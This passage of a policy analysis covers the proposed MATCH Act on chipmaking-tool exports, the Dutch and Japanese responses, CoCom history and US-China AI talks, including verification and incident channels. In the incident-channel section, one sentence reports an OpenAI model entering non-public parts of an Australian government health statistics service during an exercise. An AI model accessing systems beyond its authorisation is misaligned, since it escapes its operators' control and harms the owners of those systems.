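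|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Netherlands | No renewal of the licence to send EUV machines to China |
| October 2022 | United States | Ban on American tools and staff for advanced Chinese factories |
| July 2023 | Japan | Licences for 23 kinds of equipment |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | Licences for the most advanced immersion DUV machines and some deposition tools |
| November 2023 | United States | American licences for two older ASML immersion models bound for advanced Chinese factories |
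| September 2024 | Netherlands | Dutch licences for the same two models |
| December 2024 | United States | Controls on more foreign-made tools, with an exemption for the Netherlands and Japan |
| April 2025 | Netherlands | Licences for more measuring and inspection equipment |

The export limits for immersion machines are based on how accurately a machine can place one exposure on top of another, which matters most to factories that expose each layer several times. In 2023 the Netherlands required a licence for machines accurate to 1.5 nanometres or better. Later that year the United States set a limit of 2.4 nanometres for machines going to advanced Chinese factories, which covered two older ASML models. For almost a year, ASML, a Dutch company, needed US permission to ship those models to these factories, even though the Dutch government did not restrict them.

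The Dutch government ended this in September 2024 by requiring its own licences for those models. The machines had already needed a licence, and the main change was which government issued it. ASML said the change would not affect its financial outlook.

Supporters of the MATCH Act now want to close the gap left by the exemption of December 2024. The Vandenberg Coalition, an American foreign policy group, argues in *STATEMENT: MATCH Act* that American toolmakers cannot sell to China while Dutch and Japanese companies can sell and service tools containing advanced American technology. The statement is broadly right that American companies face tighter restrictions, but it overstates the difference, because all three countries restrict some tools and American companies still sell China many of the less advanced ones.

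### What the MATCH Act would do

In April 2026, Republicans and Democrats introduced a bill on chipmaking tools in both houses of Congress, in versions that differ on some important points. The Senate version, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), would give the Commerce and State departments 60 days to list the tools and factories it covers, and would require them to start negotiating with allies at once. After 150 days, they would have to certify, for each ally that makes such tools, either that it had adopted matching controls or that diplomacy had failed and more delay would materially undermine American security. If diplomacy had failed, the Commerce Department would have to impose American controls on that ally's exports.

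Matching controls would mean refusing licences for the listed tools anywhere in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, except at factories that foreign companies already own there, such as Samsung's in Xi'an. The list would have to include every immersion DUV machine and several kinds of etching and deposition equipment.

The bill is even stricter with certain Chinese companies. Allies would have to refuse licences to send almost any controllable item to a factory owned by SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong or the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, whatever kind of chip the factory makes. The same rule would apply to Chinese companies that make chipmaking tools and to anyone with a joint venture or research agreement with one of these companies.

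#### Servicing

The same factories would also lose access to servicing, which the bill defines broadly as installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training and maintenance advice, whether in person or remote.

The ban on servicing may be the bill's most powerful provision, because it could shrink a Chinese factory, while a ban on new machines only stops it from growing. If a hypothetical factory had 100 immersion machines, and 15% of those still working failed each year without the manufacturer's help, it would have about 61 after three years (100 × 0.85³). If Chinese engineers learned to do most of the repairs and only 5% failed each year, it would still have about 86. The effect depends on how well Chinese engineers can maintain the machines, and outsiders have little evidence about that.

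#### How American law would reach a Dutch machine

The United States normally claims control over a foreign product bound for China only if American parts make up more than a quarter of its value, or if it comes directly from certain American technology. The MATCH Act would lower that threshold to zero. It would also cover products containing chips presumably designed or made with American software or equipment, and almost any modern machine contains such chips.

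The United States has ways to enforce this. ASML's DUV light sources come from a subsidiary in San Diego, and the bill would let officials restrict the use and destination of machines containing essential American components. The House version would also have officials write to the heads of allied toolmakers to explain their obligations and the penalties, which can include prison under American export law.

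#### A threshold in the bill

One clause in the Senate text sets a numerical threshold, which is rare in the debate about AI and exports. Besides the tools it lists by name, the bill would cover equipment that China and the other three countries cannot make for themselves. To count as able to make a tool, they would have to produce enough to meet 75% of their own demand, and an advanced chipmaker elsewhere would have to be at least as willing to buy their version as the market leader's. For example, if factories in the four countries wanted 200 machines of one kind a year, toolmakers in those countries would have to supply at least 150.

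This threshold measures how well a rival can do without the tool, and therefore whether denying it works, rather than how dangerous AI has become. That is sensible to measure, but the test is very hard to pass. A Chinese machine that was slower than ASML's but good enough for SMIC would fail, and by the time one passed, ASML would probably have lost its Chinese customers anyway. The test also cannot take immersion DUV machines off the list, because the bill includes them regardless of what China can make.

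#### The two versions and the timetable

The House committee's text, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), is milder in most respects.

| | Senate text | House committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to act | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Servicing at listed factories | Licence, with a policy of refusal | Licence |
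| When a Chinese tool counts as a substitute | Meets 75% of demand and matches the leader's quality | Made "in high volume" with comparable capabilities |
| Expiry | None | After five years |

If President Trump signed the Senate text on 31 December 2026, allies would have until 30 May 2027, or until 28 August with the full extension. Under the House text they would have until 28 August, or 27 October with the extension. For the 2023 controls, Japan took 114 days from announcing its list to enforcing it, and the Netherlands took 177 days, not counting months of earlier negotiation. At that pace, even a willing Dutch government would probably need the extension to meet the Senate's deadline.

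The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the MATCH Act on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*. As of 7 December, Congress had not passed it. Darroch (2026) reports in *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* that a vote is due later in the month, while Republicans still control both houses. If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again.

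They might also use the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes and often loads with unrelated measures. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). Negotiators from the two houses could agree to add the MATCH Act to the final version.

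### How the Dutch and Japanese have responded

Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the current Dutch trade minister, set out his government's position on 12 May in written answers to Hoogeveen, a member of parliament. In *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21) aan de Ministers van Buitenlandse Handel* (2026), he said that the government shared its partners' general concern about uncontrolled exports of advanced chip technology. But he objected to the bill's extraterritorial controls, by which the United States would restrict sales by companies in other countries. He wrote that each country is responsible for its own export law, and that such broad measures could significantly reduce chip companies' revenue and weaken their market position.

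Hoogeveen asked whether a ban on servicing could force ASML to break its contracts with Chinese customers. Sjoerdsma described the proposal but did not address that question. *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma (Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking)* (2026), his answers of 15 June, likewise describes the proposal without addressing another member's question about legal claims. He also declined to speculate about Chinese retaliation or about which European laws might protect companies. This caution is normal during a negotiation, but it leaves ASML's legal position unclear.

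The June answers describe a Chinese decree that could make that position much worse. China can take countermeasures against foreign laws that it believes reach unlawfully beyond their own country's borders, and has announced a list of foreign organisations and people who help carry out those laws. If the MATCH Act passed, ASML could break American law by repairing a machine at SMIC and risk Chinese penalties by refusing.

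#### Pax Silica

In the same month, the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to coordinate chip and AI supply chains and reduce reliance on Chinese technology. Dutch officials had attended its launch in December 2025 but had not signed the declaration. Japan, South Korea, Britain and Australia had already signed. According to Darroch, the Dutch government hoped to show Congress that it was a reliable partner and that further restrictions on ASML were unnecessary.

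Joining the declaration did not stop the MATCH Act, but it is evidence that the Dutch government is willing to coordinate against dependence on China as long as it keeps control of its own exports. The declaration does not require anyone to refuse a sale, and an American supporter of the act could reasonably say that this is why it was so easy to sign.

#### The campaign against the bill

By late June, Dutch ministers had made two trips to Washington about the bill, and Sjoerdsma seemed mainly irritated by the talks, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). In November the Dutch foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners", in a statement to Politico that Stanciuc quotes. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) says the objections concern both sovereignty and the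 economic risk to ASML. Sjoerdsma said that month that talks with the Americans were going well. The scandal over Nvidia's Jensen Huang then brought new calls to keep chip technology from China, although it had nothing to do with lithography.

The Dutch parliament wrote to Congress in early December, arguing that Washington risked undermining the technological advantage it wanted to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the MATCH Act "extremely unwise" at a meeting with President Macron of France, and then announced his own appeal to American lawmakers (*Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML to US Congress*, 2026). Sjoerdsma, who is cutting short a visit to Qatar to spend two days in Washington, said, "The Netherlands cannot accept this law coming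 into effect."

Most of the public objections have come from the Netherlands, although Japan would face the same deadline. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* lists Nikon and Canon with ASML as the bill's main targets. Japan depends on American forces for its defence, which gives it a good reason to raise any objections privately.

Japan also has more to fear from China than lost sales. In 2024 Chinese officials reportedly threatened to withhold minerals that Japanese carmakers need if Japan tightened its controls on tools. In January 2026, during a dispute over Taiwan, China banned exports of dual-use goods for Japanese military purposes. Japan could dislike the bill but avoid criticizing it, either to stay on good terms with Washington or so that it can tell Beijing that Congress left it no choice. Its relative quiet is therefore weak evidence that it agrees with the bill.

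#### What the companies could lose

China provided 33% of ASML's revenue in 2025, and the company expected about 20% in 2026, according to Hoogeveen's question. The bill could put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, IO+ reported in *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). In early December, JP Morgan cut its forecast of ASML's 2028 revenue by 10% because it expected the bill to end Chinese sales of ASML's less advanced tools. If China would otherwise have provided about 20% of revenue in 2028 too, a 10% cut implies that ASML would lose roughly half its Chinese business, or lose more and sell some of the machines elsewhere.

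Tokyo Electron is at least as exposed, since it earned almost half its revenue in China in the spring of 2024 and still earned over a third there in 2025. It makes fewer products that nobody else can supply, but the MATCH Act would cover much of what it sells to the listed Chinese companies.

These shares were unusually high partly because of the controls. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, as the Dutch licence requirement approached. ASML said it was filling old orders while other customers postponed theirs, so fear of the controls cannot explain the whole rise. But both versions of the MATCH Act are written in the expectation that China will stockpile tools ahead of controls. They require officials who extend the deadline to explain how they are preventing this in the meantime.

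### What the governments disagree about

#### The threat

Washington may think AI is more dangerous than The Hague does, but neither government has published an estimate of how likely AI is to give China a decisive advantage, so outsiders can't check. Their public statements are fairly similar. Schreinemacher wrote in 2023 that semiconductors are of great strategic importance for future military uses, and Sjoerdsma says that security considerations are decisive in export control. Both versions of the MATCH Act open by stating that AI is transforming military affairs and the balance of power.

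They differ more clearly over what makes a particular sale dangerous. Suppose SMIC wants an immersion machine for a factory that makes chips for cars. A Dutch official would ask what the machine can do, who would use it and whether it could contribute to military production. Under the Senate text, the answers would hardly matter, because SMIC owns the factory and any machine would strengthen a company that also makes advanced chips. An official could apply either test, whether they were very worried about AI or thought the danger was remote.

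The American test makes more sense if AI's military value comes from a country's total computing power, since any factory that frees up capacity elsewhere then helps. The Dutch test is better suited to weapons components, where the buyer's identity matters a great deal. Beyond weapons, the Dutch framework of 2020 also aims to avoid dependence and keep technological leadership. These aims could justify refusing a sale to an entirely civilian factory, but they could also justify approving a sale that pays for ASML's research.

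#### The costs

Sales of $9 billion would equal about 0.7% of the Netherlands' annual economic output and about 0.03% of America's. Revenue is an imperfect measure of the loss, because much of it goes to foreign suppliers, including ASML's partners in Germany. Still, the same loss matters far more to the Netherlands, so its threshold under the K/(K + L) rule is higher.

The MATCH Act might even help American toolmakers relative to their foreign rivals, because the Americans already face stricter limits in China and the bill would hold their rivals to the same ones. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* advertises a level playing field in its title. The House text goes further and would forbid officials to extend the deadline in any way that would harm American companies' technological lead over allied ones.

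A control that covers only American companies loses them sales and denies China very little. Matching controls by allies are therefore better for security as well as for American business, so it would be unfair to the bill's sponsors to call it protectionism, as a Dutch critic might. But Congress would bear little of the harm if the bill proved to be a mistake. The Senate text mentions "positive incentives" for allies twice but proposes none. A commitment to buy more Dutch machines, or to help pay for supply chain repairs after Chinese retaliation, would show much more clearly that Washington took the allies' costs seriously.

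#### The legal tests

Dutch and European export policy is country-neutral, so a licence requirement applies to a product wherever it is going. Officials judge each application on its merits. Schreinemacher explained in 2022 that they can consider the destination country, but only together with the product, its possible uses and the buyer. Sjoerdsma summarises the principle by saying that export control is not an export ban. By contrast, the MATCH Act would have officials name specific countries and refuse nearly all exports to them.

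The legal difference does not explain why the Dutch and American governments are so far apart, because both versions of the bill accept allied policies that have the same practical effect as the American ones. The Netherlands could keep a country-neutral licence, examine each application and nearly always refuse the Chinese ones, as it has in effect done with EUV machines since 2019. The Dutch test does rule out refusing every Chinese application without examining it. It would also make a blanket ban on servicing ordinary factories awkward to defend, because the link to public security is weaker.

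#### Whether denial works

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that limiting sales would only push Chinese companies to build their own tools faster, according to Stanciuc. The argument is familiar, and Dassen has an obvious interest in making it. The Dutch parliament's letter makes a similar one.

The bill's sponsors want to withhold "chokepoint" tools that adversaries cannot build themselves, so their strategy depends on lithography being hard to copy. The history of EUV supports them on this point, since China has gone without the machines for seven years and SMIC still relies on repeated DUV exposures. The case for restricting immersion DUV is weaker, because China already has many of these machines, its engineers have years of experience with them, and the technology is easier to reproduce.

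A control's effect also depends on which countries join it. If the United States alone withholds an etching machine, China can buy a similar one from Tokyo Electron and loses almost nothing, but if every maker refuses, China might lose years. Japanese, American and Dutch officials could therefore each say correctly that their own country's controls would achieve little without the others, and each government's doubts give the others more reason to doubt. The MATCH Act would address this by compelling allies to join. Allies also wonder whether Washington would maintain its own controls, since it began licensing sales of fairly advanced chips to China only months before Congress asked them to give up DUV sales.

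Americans can reasonably answer that last complaint by saying that buying finished chips keeps China dependent on the seller, while buying chipmaking machines lets it make its own. But this answer is less persuasive because Congress and the president had not agreed on it first.

#### Who decides

The best evidence that the Dutch value control over the decision for its own sake comes from September 2024, when they took over licensing for the two ASML models without asking for freer sales. ASML expected no change in its finances. Similarly, with the controls of 2019 and 2023, the United States pressed for a restriction and the Netherlands eventually adopted a version of it under Dutch law. "We decide our own national security policy," Sjoerdsma said in December.

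Sovereignty is also a convenient argument for a government that wants to protect ASML, its largest company. The two motives are hard to separate because the MATCH Act threatens both Dutch control over exports and ASML's sales. If Washington offered to compensate ASML fully but kept the power to overrule The Hague, a government that cared only about money should accept, and one that cared mainly about sovereignty should refuse. Under the opposite offer, Dutch officials would keep the power to grant or refuse licences but informally promise to refuse most applications to sell immersion machines to China. The record since 2019 suggests that the Netherlands might accept some version of this, though probably not a complete end to servicing.

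Leaving the decision to each ally is a problem for the United States because one ally can undo everyone else's controls. ASML supplies most of the world's lithography machines, so a Dutch official who approves a few large orders may help China's chip industry more than a dozen American refusals can hold it back. Supporters of the bill are right that this gives the Netherlands an unusual amount of power over American security. But the United States also has power over the Netherlands, because American officials can already restrict the parts that ASML needs. Dutch governments have shared the general concern about China for years and have acted on it within their own law, so the dispute is probably mostly about costs and who decides.

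### What happened to CoCom

Western governments faced a similar problem during the Cold War. From 1950, most NATO members met in Paris as the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which Japan joined in 1952. Members agreed on lists of goods to keep from the Soviet bloc and China. CoCom had no treaty, every member had a veto, and each enforced the lists through its own law.

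Many American officials wanted export controls to weaken the Soviet economy, while Western European governments mostly wanted to withhold goods with military uses and trade in the rest. The allies could still agree on a common list of restricted goods because they didn't have to agree on why each item belonged on it. American pressure also helped, as the Battle Act of 1951 threatened to cut off aid to countries that shipped strategic goods to the Soviet bloc.

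Cooperation in CoCom, the Cold War export-control group of the United States and its allies, broke down when one side insisted on its own aims. CoCom had stricter rules for China than for the Soviet Union until 1957, when Britain dropped the extra restrictions and most other members followed. In June 1982 President Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline by extending American controls to foreign subsidiaries and licensees, although the equipment was not on CoCom's lists. Britain and France told their companies to honour their contracts, and Reagan lifted the controls that November.

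CoCom's members also enforced its controls unevenly. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway illegally sold the Soviet Union equipment that American officials blamed for making Soviet submarines quieter. CoCom closed in 1994, and its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, cannot stop a member's sales.

The MATCH Act resembles Reagan's pipeline controls more than CoCom, because allies would have no veto. But it would give them months of notice, which Reagan did not. The United States also has far more control over ASML's components than it had over the pipeline, which European companies could mostly build themselves.

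## Why Washington and Beijing cannot confirm each other's thresholds

The United States and China each have reasons to hide how capable their AI is and to mislead the other about what would make them act. If either government announced a threshold, the other would have good reason to doubt it. The Dutch and American governments know much more about each other. They disagree about ASML, but each has a fairly good idea of what the other wants because Dutch ministers answer questions in parliament, Congress publishes its bills, and ASML reports its sales by region.

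### Why rivals hide what they know

The political scientist James Fearon, one of the sceptics about AI weapons, explained the general problem in a 1995 article, "Rationalist Explanations for War". War is so destructive that some settlement would nearly always be better for both sides, and Fearon asked why they sometimes fail to reach one.

Suppose two states, A and B, dispute territory worth 100. A has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 from the fighting itself. War is then worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B, so any division that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both than war.

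Now suppose that B has secretly built an AI system that can disable A's air defences, and that A's real chance of winning is only 30%. A still expects 50 from a war and demands at least that much. But B expects 70 − 10 = 60, so it will not let A have more than 40. If A had also known about the AI system, they could have agreed on anything between 20 and 40 for A.

A state could tell its rival how capable its AI system is, but a weaker state would make the same claim to get a better deal, so the rival has little reason to believe it. A demonstration would be convincing, but the rival could then repair its defences, and the state would lose its advantage. Fearon describes this problem as private information combined with an incentive to misrepresent it. A state may exaggerate its strength to win concessions, or hide it to keep the benefit of surprise.

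Actions that a bluffing state would be unwilling to take are more convincing than words. But Fearon also described a problem that better information would not solve. A state that is growing stronger cannot guarantee that it won't exploit its strength later, so a rival may prefer to fight while it still can. If AI could change the balance of power within months, even a sincere promise to stop at some level might not reassure anyone.

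### How a rival might interpret a threshold

If the US government threatened to sabotage Chinese data centres once AI led half of the research at any Chinese laboratory, Chinese officials might take this as a sincere warning, a bluff, or an invitation to stop just below the threshold, at 45% for example.

Chinese officials would have reason to suspect that an American threat was a bluff, since making it is easy and carrying it out could start a war between nuclear powers. America's record on chips would not reassure them that its limits are firm. After the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy, and credited President Trump's "very firm line", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A year earlier, US restrictions had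 barred China from buying the H200.

The chip rules also show how a precise threshold can lead companies to design products that fall just short of it. The American rules of October 2022 covered powerful chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Within about a month, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with that rate reduced to 400. American officials dropped the data-rate threshold a year later.

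A limit on automated research would be much easier to evade, because a laboratory could change its figure by changing its definitions. Anthropic's figure for Claude, for example, depends heavily on whether the definition requires AI to lead the work or only to collaborate.

Keeping the threshold secret avoids this problem and might make a cautious rival stop earlier. But a rival cannot respect a limit it does not know about. Outsiders also cannot tell a government with a secret threshold from one that has never chosen a threshold. Chinese officials faced this uncertainty over the American licence requirement for Mythos and Fable, which named no indicator.

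### The security dilemma

Even two governments that only want to defend themselves can frighten each other. In a security dilemma, one state tries to make itself safer and makes another state less safe. The other state responds, and the first takes the response as proof of hostility. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is milder when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. A state that builds fortifications along its border alarms its neighbours less than one that buys bombers.

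Outsiders can tell very little about an owner's intentions from its AI chips. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, uses "distinguishability" to mean how easily outsiders can separate a technology's civilian uses from its military ones. Kot argues that this depends on the country as well as the technology. For instance, American officials worry much less about Taiwan's dominance in advanced chips than about China's progress. Outsiders will be more suspicious if the state can direct private companies and if civilian and defence industries are closely connected.

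Suppose an American official thinks China becomes dangerous once its armed forces use 100,000 advanced chips. Suppose also that China has 400,000 of these chips and its armed forces use 10% of them, or 40,000, which is well below the threshold. An official who can't see who uses each chip and assumes the worst would count all 400,000 and conclude that China passed the threshold long ago.

#### How American policy changed

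Kot traces American policy towards China over seven decades. In the 1980s, when both countries feared the Soviet Union, the United States sold China torpedoes and artillery-locating radar, so it hardly mattered whether a Chinese buyer was civilian or military.

After the Chinese army crushed the Tiananmen protests in 1989, the United States ended arms sales to China but wanted to keep selling commercial technology, and China's economic reforms were making its companies look more independent. From 1996, American firms could sell computers capable of up to 7 billion operations per second to Chinese civilian buyers without a licence, and up to 2 billion to military buyers. As late as 2020, about 98% by value of the controlled dual-use goods that went to China needed no licence.

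Under Xi Jinping, the Chinese government tightened its control over business and pushed civilian companies to help the armed forces, a policy known as military-civil fusion. American officials at first responded company by company, using the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply. Between May 2019 and March 2025, the number of Chinese entries listed for supporting military uses rose from 132 to 712. In October 2022 the United States went further and restricted exports of advanced chips to all buyers in China.

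This sequence fits Kot's theory, but China's armed forces also became much stronger in those years. American officials might have tightened controls even if every Chinese company had been clearly independent. Kot acknowledges that one case is weak support for a general theory. The Entity List also records American suspicions, which are sometimes wrong or hard to prove. The Pentagon removed the phone maker Xiaomi from a separate list of Chinese military companies after a legal challenge.

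Chinese officials could apply the same test to the United States. Kot cites research finding that public and private institutions are more deeply intertwined in American defence innovation than in Chinese defence innovation. The Pentagon has also used Anthropic's commercial model Claude in its targeting system. Each government could therefore sincerely regard its own AI industry as mostly civilian and the other's as mostly military.

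### What each government says it wants

#### China

China's recent plans mostly promote the wide use of AI. The "AI Plus" plan, published in August 2025 by the State Council, China's cabinet, aims for a penetration rate for AI agents and smart devices of more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. In Shanghai a month earlier, Premier Li Qiang had presented a plan for global AI governance that called for international cooperation on safety, open-source development and help for poorer countries. He also proposed a new world organisation for AI cooperation.

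An older plan, from 2017, is less reassuring to foreign readers. Kot notes that it stresses using AI for "leapfrog developments" in military capabilities. It also makes military-civil fusion one of its core missions.

Analysts disagree about whether China's leaders expect a decisive breakthrough. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended building AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, said that China was racing towards AGI. But Eric Schmidt, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, and the analyst Selina Xu argued in the *New York Times* in August 2025 that China was more interested in putting existing AI to use.

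Some Chinese executives talk about a breakthrough. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called AGI his company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that Alibaba was aiming to go beyond AGI to superintelligence. Whether analysts treat these remarks as evidence about the government depends on how closely they think Chinese companies follow the state.

China's decisions about chips are better evidence of what its leaders expect from AI than its published plans are. A government that expected little from superintelligence would publish plans for adoption, but so would one that was secretly racing and wanted to avoid interference. The chip decisions involved a sacrifice, since Beijing limited imports of the H200 while Chinese laboratories were short of compute. If its leaders expected AI to decide the balance of power by 2028, they would probably have taken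 every chip they could get.

Bessent attributes the small number of orders to China's effort to build its own chip industry, which he thinks is many years behind. That would suggest China's leaders think they have time. But they may also have feared hidden controls in American chips, or counted on smuggled and rented chips to fill the gap.

#### The United States

American statements are just as hard to interpret. Trump rejected global AI regulation at the November summit, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, but the US government also licenses the sale of fairly advanced chips to China.

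The Trump administration now calls AI "super intelligence", or SI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that Trump introduced the name after complaining that he disliked the word AI. The name is therefore very weak evidence of what his government expects the technology to do, but a Chinese analyst might still conclude from it that the administration holds the superweapon view.

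### The talks of 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May and endorsed a relationship of "strategic stability". Liu (2026) compared the two governments' accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and concluded that they meant different things by the term. The White House presented the summit as a set of practical deals, while Beijing presented it as a doctrine for the whole relationship.

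In July, Reuters reported that the two governments were planning official talks on AI. Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted the talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). A government has less reason to offer talks if its rival treats the offer as a sign of weakness.

In New York on 20 September, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the negotiators kept chip controls out of the discussion. Excluding them probably made agreement easier, but chip controls are the policy that Chinese officials most resent.

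Xi then visited Washington, and both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, also records that the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The two governments could not agree on a name for the dialogue. The White House said the leaders had chosen the term "super intelligence", but China's list refers only to AI.

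The incident channel was still mostly a plan. A week after the summit, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reported that the United States had yet to propose it. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that by 17 November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what should happen after an alert.

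#### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department announced new limits on China's access to chips. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed on human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He also said AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". These standards differ, because a small drone strike without human approval would violate the first but perhaps not the second.

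The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), quotes neither standard. It reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control, but does not mention an agreement or military decisions. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said some "joint guardrails" were needed, without giving details. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) calls them "minimum guardrails". Neither government has published a text.

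An earlier agreement was clearer, though also impossible to verify. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included the point in their own accounts of the meeting.

### What each side would have to reveal

Even if both governments sincerely wanted to confirm each other's limits, inspection would be difficult. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear weapons need distinctive facilities that inspectors can recognise, but military AI often runs on the same chips and models as civilian AI, so inspectors would have to look deep inside both the armed forces and private companies. The table applies this problem to four promises the governments might make.

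| Promise | What inspectors would need to see | What the other side could learn |
|---|---|---|
| No training run above an agreed size | Where the chips are and what they are running | Which sites to sabotage, and how many chips are there illegally |
| No model above an agreed level of hacking skill | The best models, including unreleased ones | Which of its own flaws to repair |
| AI leads no more than an agreed share of AI research | Records of how researchers work | Methods that its laboratories could copy |
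| A person approves every major strike | Command software and procedures | How quickly the armed forces can respond |

Chips are the easiest of these things to count, but the margin of error is still large. The low and high ends of the estimate Feith cites for smuggled chips differ by about 1.3 million. A secret cluster of 100,000 chips would be less than 8% of that difference, so American officials could not easily tell an honest Chinese declaration from one that left the cluster out.

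Checking a model's abilities is harder because the developer could submit a weaker version. Companies are reluctant to show their research records even to evaluators they have invited. Anthropic redacted much of METR's assessment and would presumably show Chinese inspectors even less.

A promise to keep humans in control of strikes may be the hardest to check. An inspector could watch an officer approve each target, but the armed forces could remove that step with a software update the next day. The officer might also approve targets too quickly to assess them properly.

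Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to set standards that make military AI recognisable, for example through watermarks or separate hardware. They think companies would join to keep access to valuable markets. Such marks could reassure a rival about systems that carry them, but a government that wanted to cheat would leave them off. Inspectors would therefore need some way to search for unmarked military systems.

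Governments can learn some things without each other's consent. American officials can download and test models that Chinese companies publish, and the November chip rule requires overseas data centres to identify their Chinese customers. Chinese officials can study publicly available American models. None of this reveals much about unreleased models, which may matter most.

#### A threshold for incidents

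The incident channel needs less trust than a limit on AI itself. American and Chinese security experts warn that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, either government might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked (AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, 2026). A prompt message could help only if the recipient believed it, and a government that had attacked deliberately would also want to call it an accident.

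*Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) discusses a possible model, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987. Their staff can exchange messages at any hour. A 1988 agreement also required each country to give the other at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. Both sides knew exactly what to report, and each could detect a launch with its own satellites, so a false message was likely to be exposed.

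AI incidents have no comparable definition. EconoTimes reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise. If it had entered a Chinese ministry's network instead, American officials would have had to decide whether the incident was serious enough to report, and Chinese officials would have had to decide whether to believe it was an accident.

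The two governments could begin by agreeing to report, within a fixed number of hours of discovery, any AI system that enters the other's government networks without permission. Hiding an intrusion would carry some risk, as hiding a missile launch did, because the victim might detect it independently. Neither side would have to reveal a model or a military secret to agree on this definition of a reportable incident. Trump and Xi could publish the definition when they meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

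## Whether opponents can find questions that would change their minds

Opponents in the American export debate keep fewer secrets from each other than Washington and Beijing do. They read many of the same reports and can meet to argue about them. Even so, a simple calculation shows why plenty of shared evidence might not bring them to agree. When researchers had opponents in another AI debate discuss their differences for weeks or months, the two sides barely changed their views.

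### Why shared evidence may leave people apart

A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing a particular piece of evidence. Bayes' rule describes how the evidence should change it. The rule is easiest to use with odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of it if the claim is false).

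In an invented example, two analysts advise a government that will withhold AI if the chance that the superweapon view is right reaches 25%. The first analyst puts that chance at 5% (odds of 5 to 95) and the second at 60% (odds of 60 to 40). A laboratory then announces a result that both consider three times as likely if the view is right as if it is wrong. The first analyst's odds rise to 15 to 95, or about 14%, and the second's rise to 180 to 40, or about 82%, so neither crosses the threshold.

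Both analysts have reasoned correctly and moved in the same direction, but they still give opposite advice and are further apart than before. The table shows what happens as more evidence of the same strength arrives.

| Pieces of evidence | First analyst | Second analyst | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 60% | 55 |
| 1 | 14% | 82% | 68 |
| 2 | 32% | 93% | 61 |
| 3 | 59% | 98% | 39 |
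| 4 | 81% | 99% | 18 |

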